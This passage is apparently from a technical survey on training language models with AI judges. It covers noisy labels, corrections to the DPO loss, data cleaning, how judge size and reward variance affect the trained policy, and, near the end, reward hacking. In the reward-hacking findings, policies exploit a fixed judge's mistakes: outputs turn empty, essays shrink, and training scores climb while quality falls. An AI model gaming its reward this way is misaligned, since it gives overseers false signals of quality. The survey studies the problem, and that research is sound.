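This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with $r + b\,\ell$ in place of $r$. Nothing in the labels separates the two terms, so the DPO optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + b\,\ell(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time when they differ by 100 tokens. The log-odds of that preference are 0.20, so $b$ is 0.002 per token. With $\beta = 0.1$, training to the optimum multiplies the policy's odds of giving the longer answer by $e^{0.20/0.1}$, or about 7. If the developer then uses the trained policy as the new reference model and trains to the optimum again, the total factor becomes about 55. If the reference model stays fixed, the factor remains about 7 regardless of the number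 of rounds.

A length bias that few people would notice in a single verdict can make the average answer much longer. If the reference model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, and answers are equally good at every length, the optimal policy's mean length is higher by $b/\beta$ times the variance. That is about 200 tokens, which raises the mean to about 500.

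More pairs don't help here. They reduce the effect of random errors, but they only make the policy fit $r + b\,\ell$ more precisely.

Real training stops far short of this optimum. Out of 100 pairs of equally good outputs, 55 labels push towards the longer answer and 45 towards the shorter one, so nine tenths of the updates cancel. Developers usually make only one or two passes over the pairs, at a low learning rate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports experiments in which the second pass still sharpened the policy's preferences. The policy also can't adjust each output separately, because the same weights produce all of them. The pairs contain only outputs it already writes fairly often. The formula therefore indicates the direction in which training pulls the policy, but it is a poor predictor of how long the policy's answers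 will be after a given run.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If a developer knows $e$, the loss can take it into account. Let $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ be the DPO loss for a label as given and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ the loss for the reversed label. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) combine them differently:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + e\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)$$

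$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

cDPO is the soft label described earlier, with the same softness for every pair. It doesn't undo the flips. In the example above, it would shrink the apparent preference a second time, from 0.70 to 0.60.

Chowdhury and colleagues designed rDPO to recover the original 0.90. When a quarter of the labels are wrong ($e = 0.25$), its loss is 1.5 times the loss for the given label minus 0.5 times the loss for the reversed one. Averaged over right and wrong labels, this equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. However, rDPO makes larger updates for both correct and incorrect labels. It adds $e/(1-2e)$ to every pair's gradient weight, which is 0.5 here, as much as a pair's entire weight in ordinary DPO at the start of training. The added weight stays constant, so the loss on a pair with only one label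 can keep falling without limit.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the effect of wrong preference labels using film reviews. They trained GPT-2 Large to complete reviews with positive sentiment, which a separate classifier scored from 0 to 1. The training data was 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, DPO scored 0.88, cDPO scored 0.83, and rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. However, sentiment is an easy target, and the labels were flipped at random, at a rate that was given to rDPO.

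In practice the flip rate is hard to know. Cai and Li point out that it can't be estimated from the judge's labels alone. If a judge picks the new model's output 60% of the time, the judge may be perfect and the new model slightly better, or the new model may always be better and the judge mostly guessing. Cai and Li suggest using a few tens of expert labels to tell these cases apart. Even 200 labels leave a wide range, though. In the earlier test, 65% agreement put the judge's accuracy between 58% and 72%, so rDPO's multiplier $1/(1-2e)$ could be from about 2 to 6.

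Giving rDPO the correct flip rate also doesn't help against bias. Luo and colleagues simulated a simple linear preference model whose true weights they knew, and measured the angle between the true and fitted weights. With clean labels, the angle was 0.15 radians (9 degrees). With random flips, it averaged 0.38 radians (22 degrees) for both DPO and rDPO, though rDPO estimated the size of the weights much better. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to quality, the angle grew to 0.59 radians (34 degrees), again with no difference between the two methods.

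### Correcting individual pairs

Other methods try to find the wrong labels. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each pair's label is flipped, using the outputs' lengths, how predictable they are under the policy and the gap between their implicit rewards. Their method, FA-DPO, ignores a pair if this probability is one half and reverses its label if it is higher. The features stay the same when the two outputs are swapped, so FA-DPO can learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths differ greatly, but not that the judge favours the longer output.

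During training, PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) and RW-DPO (Luo and colleagues) compare each label with the preference implied by the policy's own probabilities. PLC-DPO treats each label as partly correct, partly flipped and partly a tie, and blends the losses for the three cases. RW-DPO gives each pair a weight, where 1 means trust the label, 0.5 means ignore it and 0 means reverse it. The weight stays at exactly 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label.

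Methods that detect flipped labels cannot reliably repair close pairs. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, a method that sees one label per pair will misjudge whether it was flipped 10% of the time for a 90% preference and 45% of the time for a 55% preference, even if it knows the true preference. In their simulation with flips only on clear pairs, RW-DPO found 95% of the flips and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the correct labels. But a small judge makes many of its errors on close pairs, where a single label gives little evidence of a flip.

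They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, after flipping some labels at random. The table shows how often an 8B reward model preferred each policy's outputs to those of a policy trained with DPO on the original labels. Both cDPO and rDPO used the true flip rate.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
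|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Even with 30% of labels flipped, DPO probably still improved the policy. In a similar setup with one pass over the data, Cho and colleagues found that the untrained model won only 21.6% of comparisons against a DPO-trained policy. The decline was steeper in other experiments. Xu, Ye and colleagues cite a result by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which flipping 10% more labels cut the win rate by 30%.

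PLC-DPO and RW-DPO seem almost unaffected by the flips, but probably not because they identify the flipped pairs. Of the pairs PLC-DPO corrected, 10%, 20% and 30% were flipped, exactly what random corrections would achieve. RW-DPO did better, at 26% to 51%, but its win rates were about the same as PLC-DPO's. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added. They may have been correcting errors already in UltraFeedback, or their softer targets may keep the policy from fitting each label too closely.

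On ordinary UltraFeedback labels, correcting every pair equally gained almost nothing over DPO. Cho and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared each method with DPO on UltraFeedback's test prompts. The two methods that correct every pair equally, cDPO and rDPO, won 47–49% and 47–50% of comparisons, while PLC-DPO won 52–59%.

Using the policy to check labels can backfire when the judge is biased. If most labels favour longer answers, the policy learns to favour them too. It will then disagree with the labels that correctly prefer a short answer, and the method may weaken or reverse them. Luo and colleagues' proofs assume that the policy starts out pointing in roughly the right direction, and they note that label flips tied to a feature can break this assumption. In their simulation of such flips, RW-DPO reduced the angle only from 0.59 to 0.57 radians.

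### Removing pairs or flipping their labels

A developer can also clean the data before training. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets, training Llama 3 8B with DPO each time. The methods used GPT-4o, reward models, or simple measures of the text to find suspect labels. Several came in two versions, one that removed suspect pairs and one that flipped their labels. The table gives the average score a separate reward model assigned to the trained policy's outputs. Scores are comparable only within a column.

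| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect pairs worked better than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 cases, counting all the methods with both versions. One reason is that many suspect pairs have no correct label. When Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping the label can't make such a pair useful, and flipping a correct label does harm.

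The majority vote of six reward models also did better than GPT-4o as a single judge. When both outputs were harmful, GPT-4o still had to prefer one, so it kept about half of these pairs by chance. The six reward models tended to split their votes, which made removal more likely. Part of the advantage may be artificial, because a reward model also did the scoring and may share biases with the six that voted. In GPT-4o's comparisons, policies trained on majority-cleaned data also won or tied 65–77% of the time. Because ties count as successes, a policy no better than its opponent can score above 50%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, flipping by majority vote halved the reward score, but the resulting policy still won or tied 55% of the time.

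Cleaning the data helped more than correcting the loss. On the uncleaned data, rDPO scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets. Removing the pairs that the majority flagged raised rDPO's scores on all four, but they stayed below DPO's scores on the uncleaned data. rDPO assumes that labels are flipped at random at a fixed rate, which evidently doesn't describe the faults in these datasets well.

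Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the pairs that were hardest for models to learn in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They split UltraFeedback in half, trained a model on each half and measured its loss on the other, repeating this three times. They then trained only on the 50% of pairs with the lowest loss. For Llama 3 8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% with DPO on all pairs to 24.9%. Flipping suspect labels gave 19.1%, and label smoothing, as in cDPO, gave 17.7%.

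Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs are mostly too difficult for the model rather than mislabelled. In a test on a smaller dataset, flipping the hardest 40% of labels didn't help. Larger models also benefited from more of the hard pairs, with the best share rising from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. The flipping test rules out labels that are mostly wrong, but not labels that are close to random, since flipping a random label gives another random label. A small judge's labels on close pairs are often nearly random, so removing those pairs makes sense under either explanation.

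This filter can also strengthen a bias. If length predicts most labels, pairs in which the longer answer won are easy to learn, and the exceptions look hard. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. For Llama 3 8B, the plain win rate rose by 9.8 points, but the length-corrected win rate rose by only 6.7.

### Preferences that no single score fits

Circular verdicts break the assumption, made so far, that the judge's verdicts reflect a score for each output, biased or not. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. For any scores $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_C$, the differences $s_A - s_B$, $s_B - s_C$ and $s_C - s_A$ add up to zero, but the judge's log-odds add up to $3\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 1.22$. Three equal scores fit these verdicts best, so the DPO optimum keeps the relative odds that the three outputs had under the reference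 model.

Circular preferences can mislead training when some are much weaker than others. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) build test cases in which one of three preferences is very slight. For example, A might beat B 53% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A 80% of the time. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores rank B first and A last, and give B a 68% chance of beating A, although B actually beats A only 47% of the time.

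Equilibrium methods such as SPPO, described earlier, don't need a score. In this example, the equilibrium policy produces A and B about 48% of the time each and C about 5% of the time. A policy that always chose its best reply to the previous one could go round the circle forever. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, prevent this by keeping each new policy close to both the last policy and the original reference model. Their method, INPO, aims in each round for

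$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\eta}\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\eta}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi_t)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the probability that $y$ beats an output of the current policy. A larger $\eta$ makes the steps smaller, and a larger $\tau$ strengthens the pull towards the reference model. Unlike SPPO, INPO doesn't need to estimate this probability for each output. It samples two outputs, asks which is better, and trains the policy to increase the winner's log-odds over the loser by a fixed amount, after adjusting for both earlier models.

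INPO keeps the original reference model in its formula, so a bias doesn't compound from round to round as it does when the developer resets the reference. At the equilibrium, the judge's preferences can change the relative odds of two outputs by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$. But as with SPPO, the equilibrium reflects those preferences, including any bias toward longer outputs. Starting from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, INPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, slightly below what Sun and colleagues got from repeated DPO, though the starting models differed.

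How much these methods can gain depends on how poorly a single score fits the judge's preferences. A single score seems to fit PairRM fairly well. On real model outputs, Ahmed and colleagues found that only 1.4% of triples were circular, and the best single score missed PairRM's preferences by 3.1 percentage points on average.

A small judging error can also change the equilibrium a lot. If an error turned A's 53% win rate against B into 47%, B would beat both other outputs, and the equilibrium would change from an even mix of A and B to B alone. Ahmed and colleagues therefore train a policy to do well under the worst preferences within a fixed distance of the judge's. They used PairRM to train 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models to summarise posts, and had three larger models compare the summaries with those of an ordinary equilibrium method. The robust policy won 58–73% of comparisons in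 five of six tests and 49% in the other. Because this approach covers all preferences within the fixed distance, it can guard against a small bias as well as random error, but a strong bias can put people's real preferences beyond that distance.

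## Does a stronger judge produce a better policy?

Corrected losses, data cleaning and equilibrium methods all work with a judge that makes errors. A developer can also switch to a stronger judge, and fewer wrong labels should then produce a better policy. Experiments that vary the judge while keeping the policy, prompts and training method fixed give mixed support for this. In one, a judge the size of the policy did almost as well as a judge twenty times larger. In others, the larger judge produced a clearly better policy, and in a few, the more accurate judge produced a worse one.

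### Labellers of several sizes, 2023–2024

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also measured how often three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with people about which of two summaries was better. The largest model agreed 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. If the people were always right and the models' errors were random, the smallest model would need to label almost five times as many pairs as the largest to teach a preference equally well. But these figures only measure how well the labels match people's choices, and a policy trained on better labels need not be better in proportion.

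In that method the labeller runs only once, before reinforcement learning begins, so even a large one may be affordable. In online AI feedback, the 2024 method described earlier, the labeller runs throughout training, so a larger one adds to the developer's costs for the whole run. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) used online DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Labels from a model of the same size improved its overall performance, while labels from a 34-billion-parameter model in the same family brought more consistent gains across benchmarks.

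In an early experiment, a much smaller labeller matched human labels but didn't clearly beat them. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, fine-tuned OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model, on part of a dataset of human preferences about chatbot answers, then used it to label the rest. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy on those labels with DPO. A separate reward model gave the policy's outputs an average score of 4.84, compared with 4.63 for a policy trained on human labels for the same pairs and about 2.2 for the policy before any fine-tuning. Across five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 for the model's labels and 4.67 for the human labels, a gap well within the variation between splits.

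Replacing OPT-125M with a fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model or a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B made little difference. Labels from GPT-4 produced a slightly worse policy, but GPT-4 differed from OPT-125M in training as well as size. It was given only a prompt, while OPT-125M had been trained on thousands of human choices from the same dataset.

OPT-125M succeeded as a labeller even though it agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. To test whether random errors would do as little damage, Tao and Li flipped 39.4% of the human labels at random. These labels agreed with people as often as OPT-125M's did, but the resulting policy scored 3.91, almost a full point lower than the policy trained on OPT-125M's labels. OPT-125M mostly disagreed with people about pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label does little harm. In 44% of the disagreements, the reward model gave the higher score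 to OPT-125M's choice.

The policy in this experiment learned from a fixed collection of other models' answers, so the labeller never judged the policy's own answers. Most later experiments have the judge assess fresh outputs from the policy, and use stronger policies whose faults are harder to spot.

### Small judges that keep up

In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. Their method then works backwards through the judge's network to estimate how much each token contributed to the verdict, and divides the reward among the tokens in proportion to those estimates. The judge is normally a frozen copy of the untrained policy (a later section covers self-judging). In one comparison,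 they replaced this judge with larger models and had Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct grade the trained policies.

| Judge during training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, the policy's own copy | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
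| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | 45.3 |

Training with the 1.5B judge produced 94% of the average improvement achieved with the 30B judge, and Llama 3.1 8B was no better than the 1.5B judge on average. The method of turning verdicts into rewards mattered more than the choice of judge. On HealthBench, policies trained with token-level rewards scored 5.0 points higher than those trained with ordinary GRPO, while policies trained with the best and worst judges were 2.2 points apart.

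The grader is closely related to the largest judge, which should have favored the policy trained with that judge. That policy's lead was still tiny, which is fairly convincing evidence that the largest judge gave little advantage. But the rubrics made judging easier than choosing between two whole answers without them. With a rubric, a judge that can't identify which symptoms call for an ambulance can still check whether an answer recommends calling one.

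The choice of judge also made little difference in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), which trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to write critiques that lead to better revisions. The judges compared each initial answer with its revision. They ranged from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B to reward models and trained judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the critic could also act as its own judge. Self-judging did about as well as the stronger judges, and PairRM was the only alternative that did not fit this pattern. A revision based on a good critique often fixes an obvious fault, so it is probably easier to compare with its draft than two independent samples are with each other.

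### Larger judges that do better

Judge size mattered much more in creative writing, where the judges had no rubric. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-32B to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit, and used it as the gold standard. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its verdicts, and used each judge to label fresh pairs of stories during online DPO. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the trainer dropped pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out.

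The 32B model also compared the trained policies, and Raychev and colleagues converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. On this scale, a policy that leads by $d$ points should win with probability $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. With a 4B policy and judges that answered only A or B, the policy's rating rose with the size of the judge, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Averaged over each run's five best snapshots, the rating was 1467 with the 4B judge, 1513 with the 8B judge and 1630 with the 14B judge. The policy trained with the 14B judge should therefore beat the one trained with the 4B judge about 72% of the time.

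Raychev and colleagues call judge scale a major driver of the outcome, but policy size had a larger effect. In a line fitted to their results for judges that answer only A or B, doubling the judge's size added 136 points and doubling the policy's size added 176. With 12 billion parameters in total, an 8B policy with a 4B judge scored 1645, while a 4B policy with an 8B judge scored 1513. Each configuration was run only once, so the slopes are rough.

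Training the judge made a bigger difference than making it larger. In a separate set of ratings with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, the best policy snapshot reached 961 with a trained A-or-B judge and 476 with the same judge model before that training. That gap corresponds to a win rate of about 94% for the higher-rated policy. Part of the gap is expected, because the trained judges learned to imitate the model that later scored their policies, but it still suggests that zero-shot judges produce weaker policies.

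*RANGER* (2026) found something like a minimum size for the judge. It trained an agent to search a graph of linked information, using Mistral models of three sizes to reward relevant search paths. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the agent did worse than the baseline method. It did much better with the 24-billion-parameter judge, and only a little better still with the 128-billion-parameter one. The 8B judge also gave the highest rewards of the three, so judging by the training reward alone, its training would have seemed to be going well.

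In *QUBRIC* (2026), which also used rubrics, a 32B judge was competitive with a 235B judge and with one of Anthropic's Sonnet models. The 235B judge less often passed or failed every output in a group. Sonnet rewarded longer answers, and more outputs from the policy trained with it hit the length limit.

Two judges can also differ in ways that a single ranking by strength doesn't show. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base under five judges with the same rubrics. On health questions, the resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339. Qwen's own publicly available instruction-tuned 4B model scored 0.307, so the choice of judge determined whether the trained policy beat it. No judge was best on every kind of health question, and training with several of them made the answers much longer.

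### More accurate judges that teach worse

Raychev and colleagues also trained a reasoning judge at each size. On fixed pairs of stories, it agreed with the gold standard more often than the A-or-B judge of the same size did. But when they used the judges to train policies, the A-or-B judge produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Its average lead of 107 points corresponds to a win rate of about 65%. In another test, a partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the same judge after more training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

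The gold standard is an A-or-B judge from the same model family, so it may share preferences with the judges that did well. When a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared some of the policies, those trained with A-or-B judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. One of the winning policies also opened 94% of its stories with the same line, which suggests that a high rating didn't mean varied writing. The result is good evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs didn't predict the gold standard's rating, but much weaker evidence that training with the A-or-B judges produced better stories.

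In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal with a different kind of judge. Most of their judges are probes, in which a frozen language model processes the answer and one criterion, and a small classifier turns the model's internal state into a probability that the answer meets the criterion. They trained the classifiers on GPT-4o's verdicts, used each judge to train Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on science questions, and had GPT-4o grade the results. Agreement in the table is macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to criteria that GPT-4o judged met and unmet.

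| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model with a prompt | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with any of the judges raised the policy's score well above the untrained 0.232. Among the probes, agreement with GPT-4o rose steadily with size, but the policy's score was highest with the 1.7B probe and lowest with the 8B probe. The prompted 8B judge agreed with GPT-4o far less often than any of the probes, yet its policy had the second-highest score.

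Each score comes from one training run and 100 test questions. The 95% intervals for the 1.7B probe (0.573 to 0.708) and the prompted judge (0.523 to 0.662) overlap, so the order of the two scores could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the 1.7B and 8B probes. Xie and colleagues suggest that this gap arose because the 8B probe gave nearly the same reward to every output in a group.

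### Why a reward has to vary

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a judge puts two outputs, but reinforcement learning also uses the distance between their rewards. Let $r(y)$ be the reward for output $y$ and $\bar r$ the average reward for the policy's outputs to the same prompt. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

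By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2}$$

The second factor depends only on the policy. If the reward hardly varies across the policy's own outputs, the first factor is close to zero and the policy barely changes, even if the judge ranks every pair correctly.

Suppose a policy writes a good, a middling and a bad answer with equal probability, and their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0. One judge scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, which ranks all three correctly. Another scores them 0.9, 0 and 0.1, so it ranks the bad answer above the middling one and gets only two of the three pairs right. If training can adjust the probability of each answer separately, the policy's average true quality at first rises 20 times as fast with the second judge.

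A higher learning rate would help the first judge catch up, and GRPO has a similar effect because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. In this example, the division stretches 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 to 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the policy then learns about 23% faster from the accurate judge than from the other one. But the division can't recover differences that are missing from the judge's scores. A judge that has to print a score from 1 to 10 might give all three answers a 5, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. If the scores differ only through random error, the division magnifies the error so that it looks like a real preference.

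*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this problem by the share of tied pairs in a group. If a judge gives six of eight outputs 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs (53.6%) are tied. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, the six tied outputs each get an advantage of 0.47, the seventh gets −0.28 and the last gets −2.56. The policy learns mainly to avoid the worst output, and nothing about which of the six is best.

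A constant score also adds nothing when a developer combines it with another reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that writes plans for a second model to carry out. Its reward combines the plan's success with a judge's score for reasoning quality. If the judge gives every plan for a problem the same score, the combined reward only shifts and rescales the reward for success. GRPO's normalisation removes the shift and the scale, so the policy trains as if there were no judge.

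There is little evidence that this happened in Xie and colleagues' experiment. They examined only eight groups of four outputs per judge, all from the end of the comparison. By then the policy had trained against its judge for 800 steps, so uniformly high rewards might be a result of the training as well as the reason it went badly. How much the rewards vary also depends on the policy. Every output of a better policy may meet a criterion that only half of a weak policy's outputs meet, in which case the same judge provides less training signal for the better policy.

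Small gaps mostly don't affect pairwise judges, because they have to name a winner. DPO treats a narrow win and a clear one as the same label, and an output's share of wins under GRPO doesn't depend on how narrow the wins were. When a pairwise judge barely distinguishes between two outputs, its verdict depends on the order in which they are presented. Reward variance is therefore a poor explanation for the reversal in Raychev and colleagues' study, which used pairwise verdicts and DPO. They suggest that equally accurate judges can make mistakes on different pairs and so push the policy in different directions, as the two sets of labels with 60.6% agreement did in Tao and Li's experiment.

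Variation isn't good in itself, of course. A judge that scored answers by their length, or by rolling dice, would produce plenty of it.

### Who scores the policy, and after how long

A weak judge can seem to produce a good policy if it also evaluates that policy. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three policies with about 2 to 3 billion parameters by online DPO. Their weak labeller was an older reward model based on DeBERTa, and their strong one was an 8B reward model from Skywork. Each labeller was also used to compare the policy trained on its labels with the starting version. For Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness prompts, the trained policy's win rate was 97.9% with DeBERTa and 60.9% with Skywork. But the policy's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 5.3 points after training with DeBERTa and rose by 1.2 points after training with Skywork.

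In another run, a 7B reward model built for safety trained Gemma 2B. By step 500, all 16 sampled outputs were empty, and the reward model still preferred the trained policy more than 70% of the time.

The benchmark changes give a fairer comparison than the win rates. The table shows these changes in percentage points, averaged over the three policies, for runs in which Oh and colleagues chose at random which pairs to label.

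| Labeller | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (weak) | −9.7 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| Skywork 8B (strong) | +0.6 | +0.1 | −9.8 |

The weak labeller did damage on harmlessness, and the strong one did just as much on UltraFeedback. Most of the large drops varied so much between repeated runs that one run in three probably collapsed while the others changed little. The benchmarks test general abilities such as common-sense reasoning, so they can detect a collapse but not which of two healthy policies gives more helpful answers. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B and three sizes of GPT-5 as labellers, benchmark accuracy changed by less than half a point in every case.

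*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) shows that very little data can produce an apparent success. Qian trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy to write short Chinese essays, using only 89 pairs labelled by GLM-5.3-Flash. The same judge then preferred the trained policy's essays in 18 of 24 held-out comparisons, with two losses and four ties. Those comparisons cover only eight prompts, and Qian used no other judge for training or scoring.

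Some of the improvement was real, since the policy stopped repeating itself. But its typical essay also shrank from 237 to 151 characters, and the judge had preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs where its verdict was consistent. When Qian trained on 240 pairs, the typical length fell to 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300.

Short runs like this one favour weak judges. An untuned policy has faults that almost any judge can see, such as repetition or a missing answer, and removing them brings a large early gain. Later gains depend on finer judgments, and the policy also has more time to find the judge's blind spots. Raychev and colleagues' policies wrote about 177,000 stories for their judges in 460 steps, nearly seven times as many outputs as Xie and colleagues' policies wrote in 800 steps. Length of training could therefore explain part of why judge size mattered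 so much more in Raychev and colleagues' study, though the tasks and judges differed too. The ranking of judges also changed during that study. An untrained reasoning judge's policy was behind for much of the run but ahead at step 460, after the trained judge's policy had declined from its peak. The next section covers such declines.

The size of the difference also depends on how success is measured. A small improvement in most outputs can produce a high win rate while barely changing the average rubric score. Although the smallest and largest judges in *Grad2Reward* differ by only 0.7 points, a direct comparison of the policies might therefore show a preference for one of them. That comparison would be more convincing with an evaluator from outside the judges' model family, since related models may reward the same flaws.

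The rubric experiments are probably too optimistic for a developer who wants Llama 3.1 8B to choose between two whole outputs, because they split the judgment into small questions. The earliest success with a tiny labeller relied on thousands of human labels. Raychev and colleagues tested a setup closer to the developer's, using a 4B judge as released, and it produced a much weaker policy than the trained judge did at its best.

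## What happens when a policy is trained for long against a fixed small judge?

A fixed judge makes the same kinds of mistakes throughout training, while the policy's outputs keep changing. Once the easy early gains run out, outputs that exploit those mistakes score higher than outputs that don't, and training makes the exploiting outputs more common. The reward then keeps rising while quality on a trusted measure (the gold standard) stalls or falls, which is known as reward hacking. Two studies from 2026 tracked this process, one on open-ended prompts and the other on school mathematics.

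### 1,200 steps with judges that only give a score

Liu and colleagues needed a gold standard for prompts without an answer key, so they used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to score outputs from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores. The resulting judges had a large advantage over a zero-shot judge because they had learned to imitate the model that would later evaluate the policies trained against them.

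Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies with GRPO: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, in which a policy generated at least 1.2 million outputs. During training, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

When judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum of 9 from their training judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then fell, and every run ended in severe reward hacking, regardless of the judge's size. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and led to a higher peak. A developer with a 14B judge could therefore train for longer than one with a 4B judge, but would still have to stop near the peak and could not locate it from the training judge's scores.

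Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with the 14B judge. The first was a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model, much as $\beta$ restrains the policy in DPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, and saw similar reward hacking with all of them. One likely reason is that the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it penalizes a real improvement and an exploit equally if they are equally far from the reference model.

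The second remedy was a rubric for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b. The rubrics raised the fine-tuned judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but the policies hacked this judge too. Rubrics had worked well for the small judges in the previous section, but the policies that Xie and colleagues trained with rubrics wrote less than a fortieth as many outputs as these policies did.

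### Judges that reason before they score

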